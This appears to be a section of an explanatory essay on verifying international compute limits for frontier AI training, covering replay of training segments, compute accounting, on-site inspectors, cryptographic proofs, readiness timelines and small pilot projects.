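The case for relying on replay is least clear for a compute ceiling. If a cluster is too small to exceed the limit even at full speed, inspectors may only have to count its chips. Once a developer has enough chips for several large runs, inspectors need to know that it hasn't declared one run over the limit as several smaller ones. They can find out by checking how each run started and replaying parts of it.

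Whenever an agreement restricts training, inspectors also need to account for computing use. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides this into confirming that visible computing is used as declared and that no computing is hidden. Even a rule that companies must get approval before each training run requires both checks.

Lifland also doubts that limiting training runs is enough. If researchers keep improving their algorithms while large runs are on hold, the unused improvements build up. Capabilities could then jump when someone approves the next run, and a rival could steal the improvements in the meantime. Replay can't prevent this. It can confirm that a run stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP, but not that a model trained with that much compute is as harmless as one would have been when states agreed on the limit.

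AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an agreement does not have to wait for new technology. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, code and records of chip use. Inspections could start much sooner than replay in a sealed cluster, and inspectors might catch things that replay misses, such as employees discussing an undeclared run. But inspectors with that much access would learn how the models work. Privacy-preserving tools would therefore be needed mainly for states that refused such access, which could not agree to anything without them.

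### How close the tools are

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that partial replay in a trusted data center was one to five years away, or 2029 at the latest. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* gives a similar date for a working version of its cryptographic alternative. Scher and Thiergart also consider a stronger system, in which an international authority restricts chips to inference or to training approved models. This system would provide much confidence only if it covered a large share of the world's AI chips.

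The unsolved tasks that Baker and colleagues list, including trusted clusters and tests for deceptive code and data, concern computing on the scale of thousands of chips for several months. Even if researchers solved them all, a developer could still make a later change that takes a thousand chips less than a day.

Shih, Song and colleagues are similarly cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 24, 2026). They discuss approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which they treat as complementary. They judge that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with governments and industry.

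Testing has begun on a small scale. Amodo has its own recomputation pilot on a single rack of chips. It also describes a project at the startup Lucid Computing, which has fitted racks of H100 servers in a research cluster with measuring equipment. A government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods there. That team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including the failures, so the results should be more informative than if the designers chose the attacks.

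There seems to be no public example of a developer letting an outside party replay part of a large training run. Replaying one 120-step segment of a run like Llama's would cost about $10,000 in computing. The bigger obstacle is that the developer would have to share a full checkpoint, the training data for those steps and the exact settings. A company that already publishes its models' weights would have the least to lose by being the first to allow a replay.
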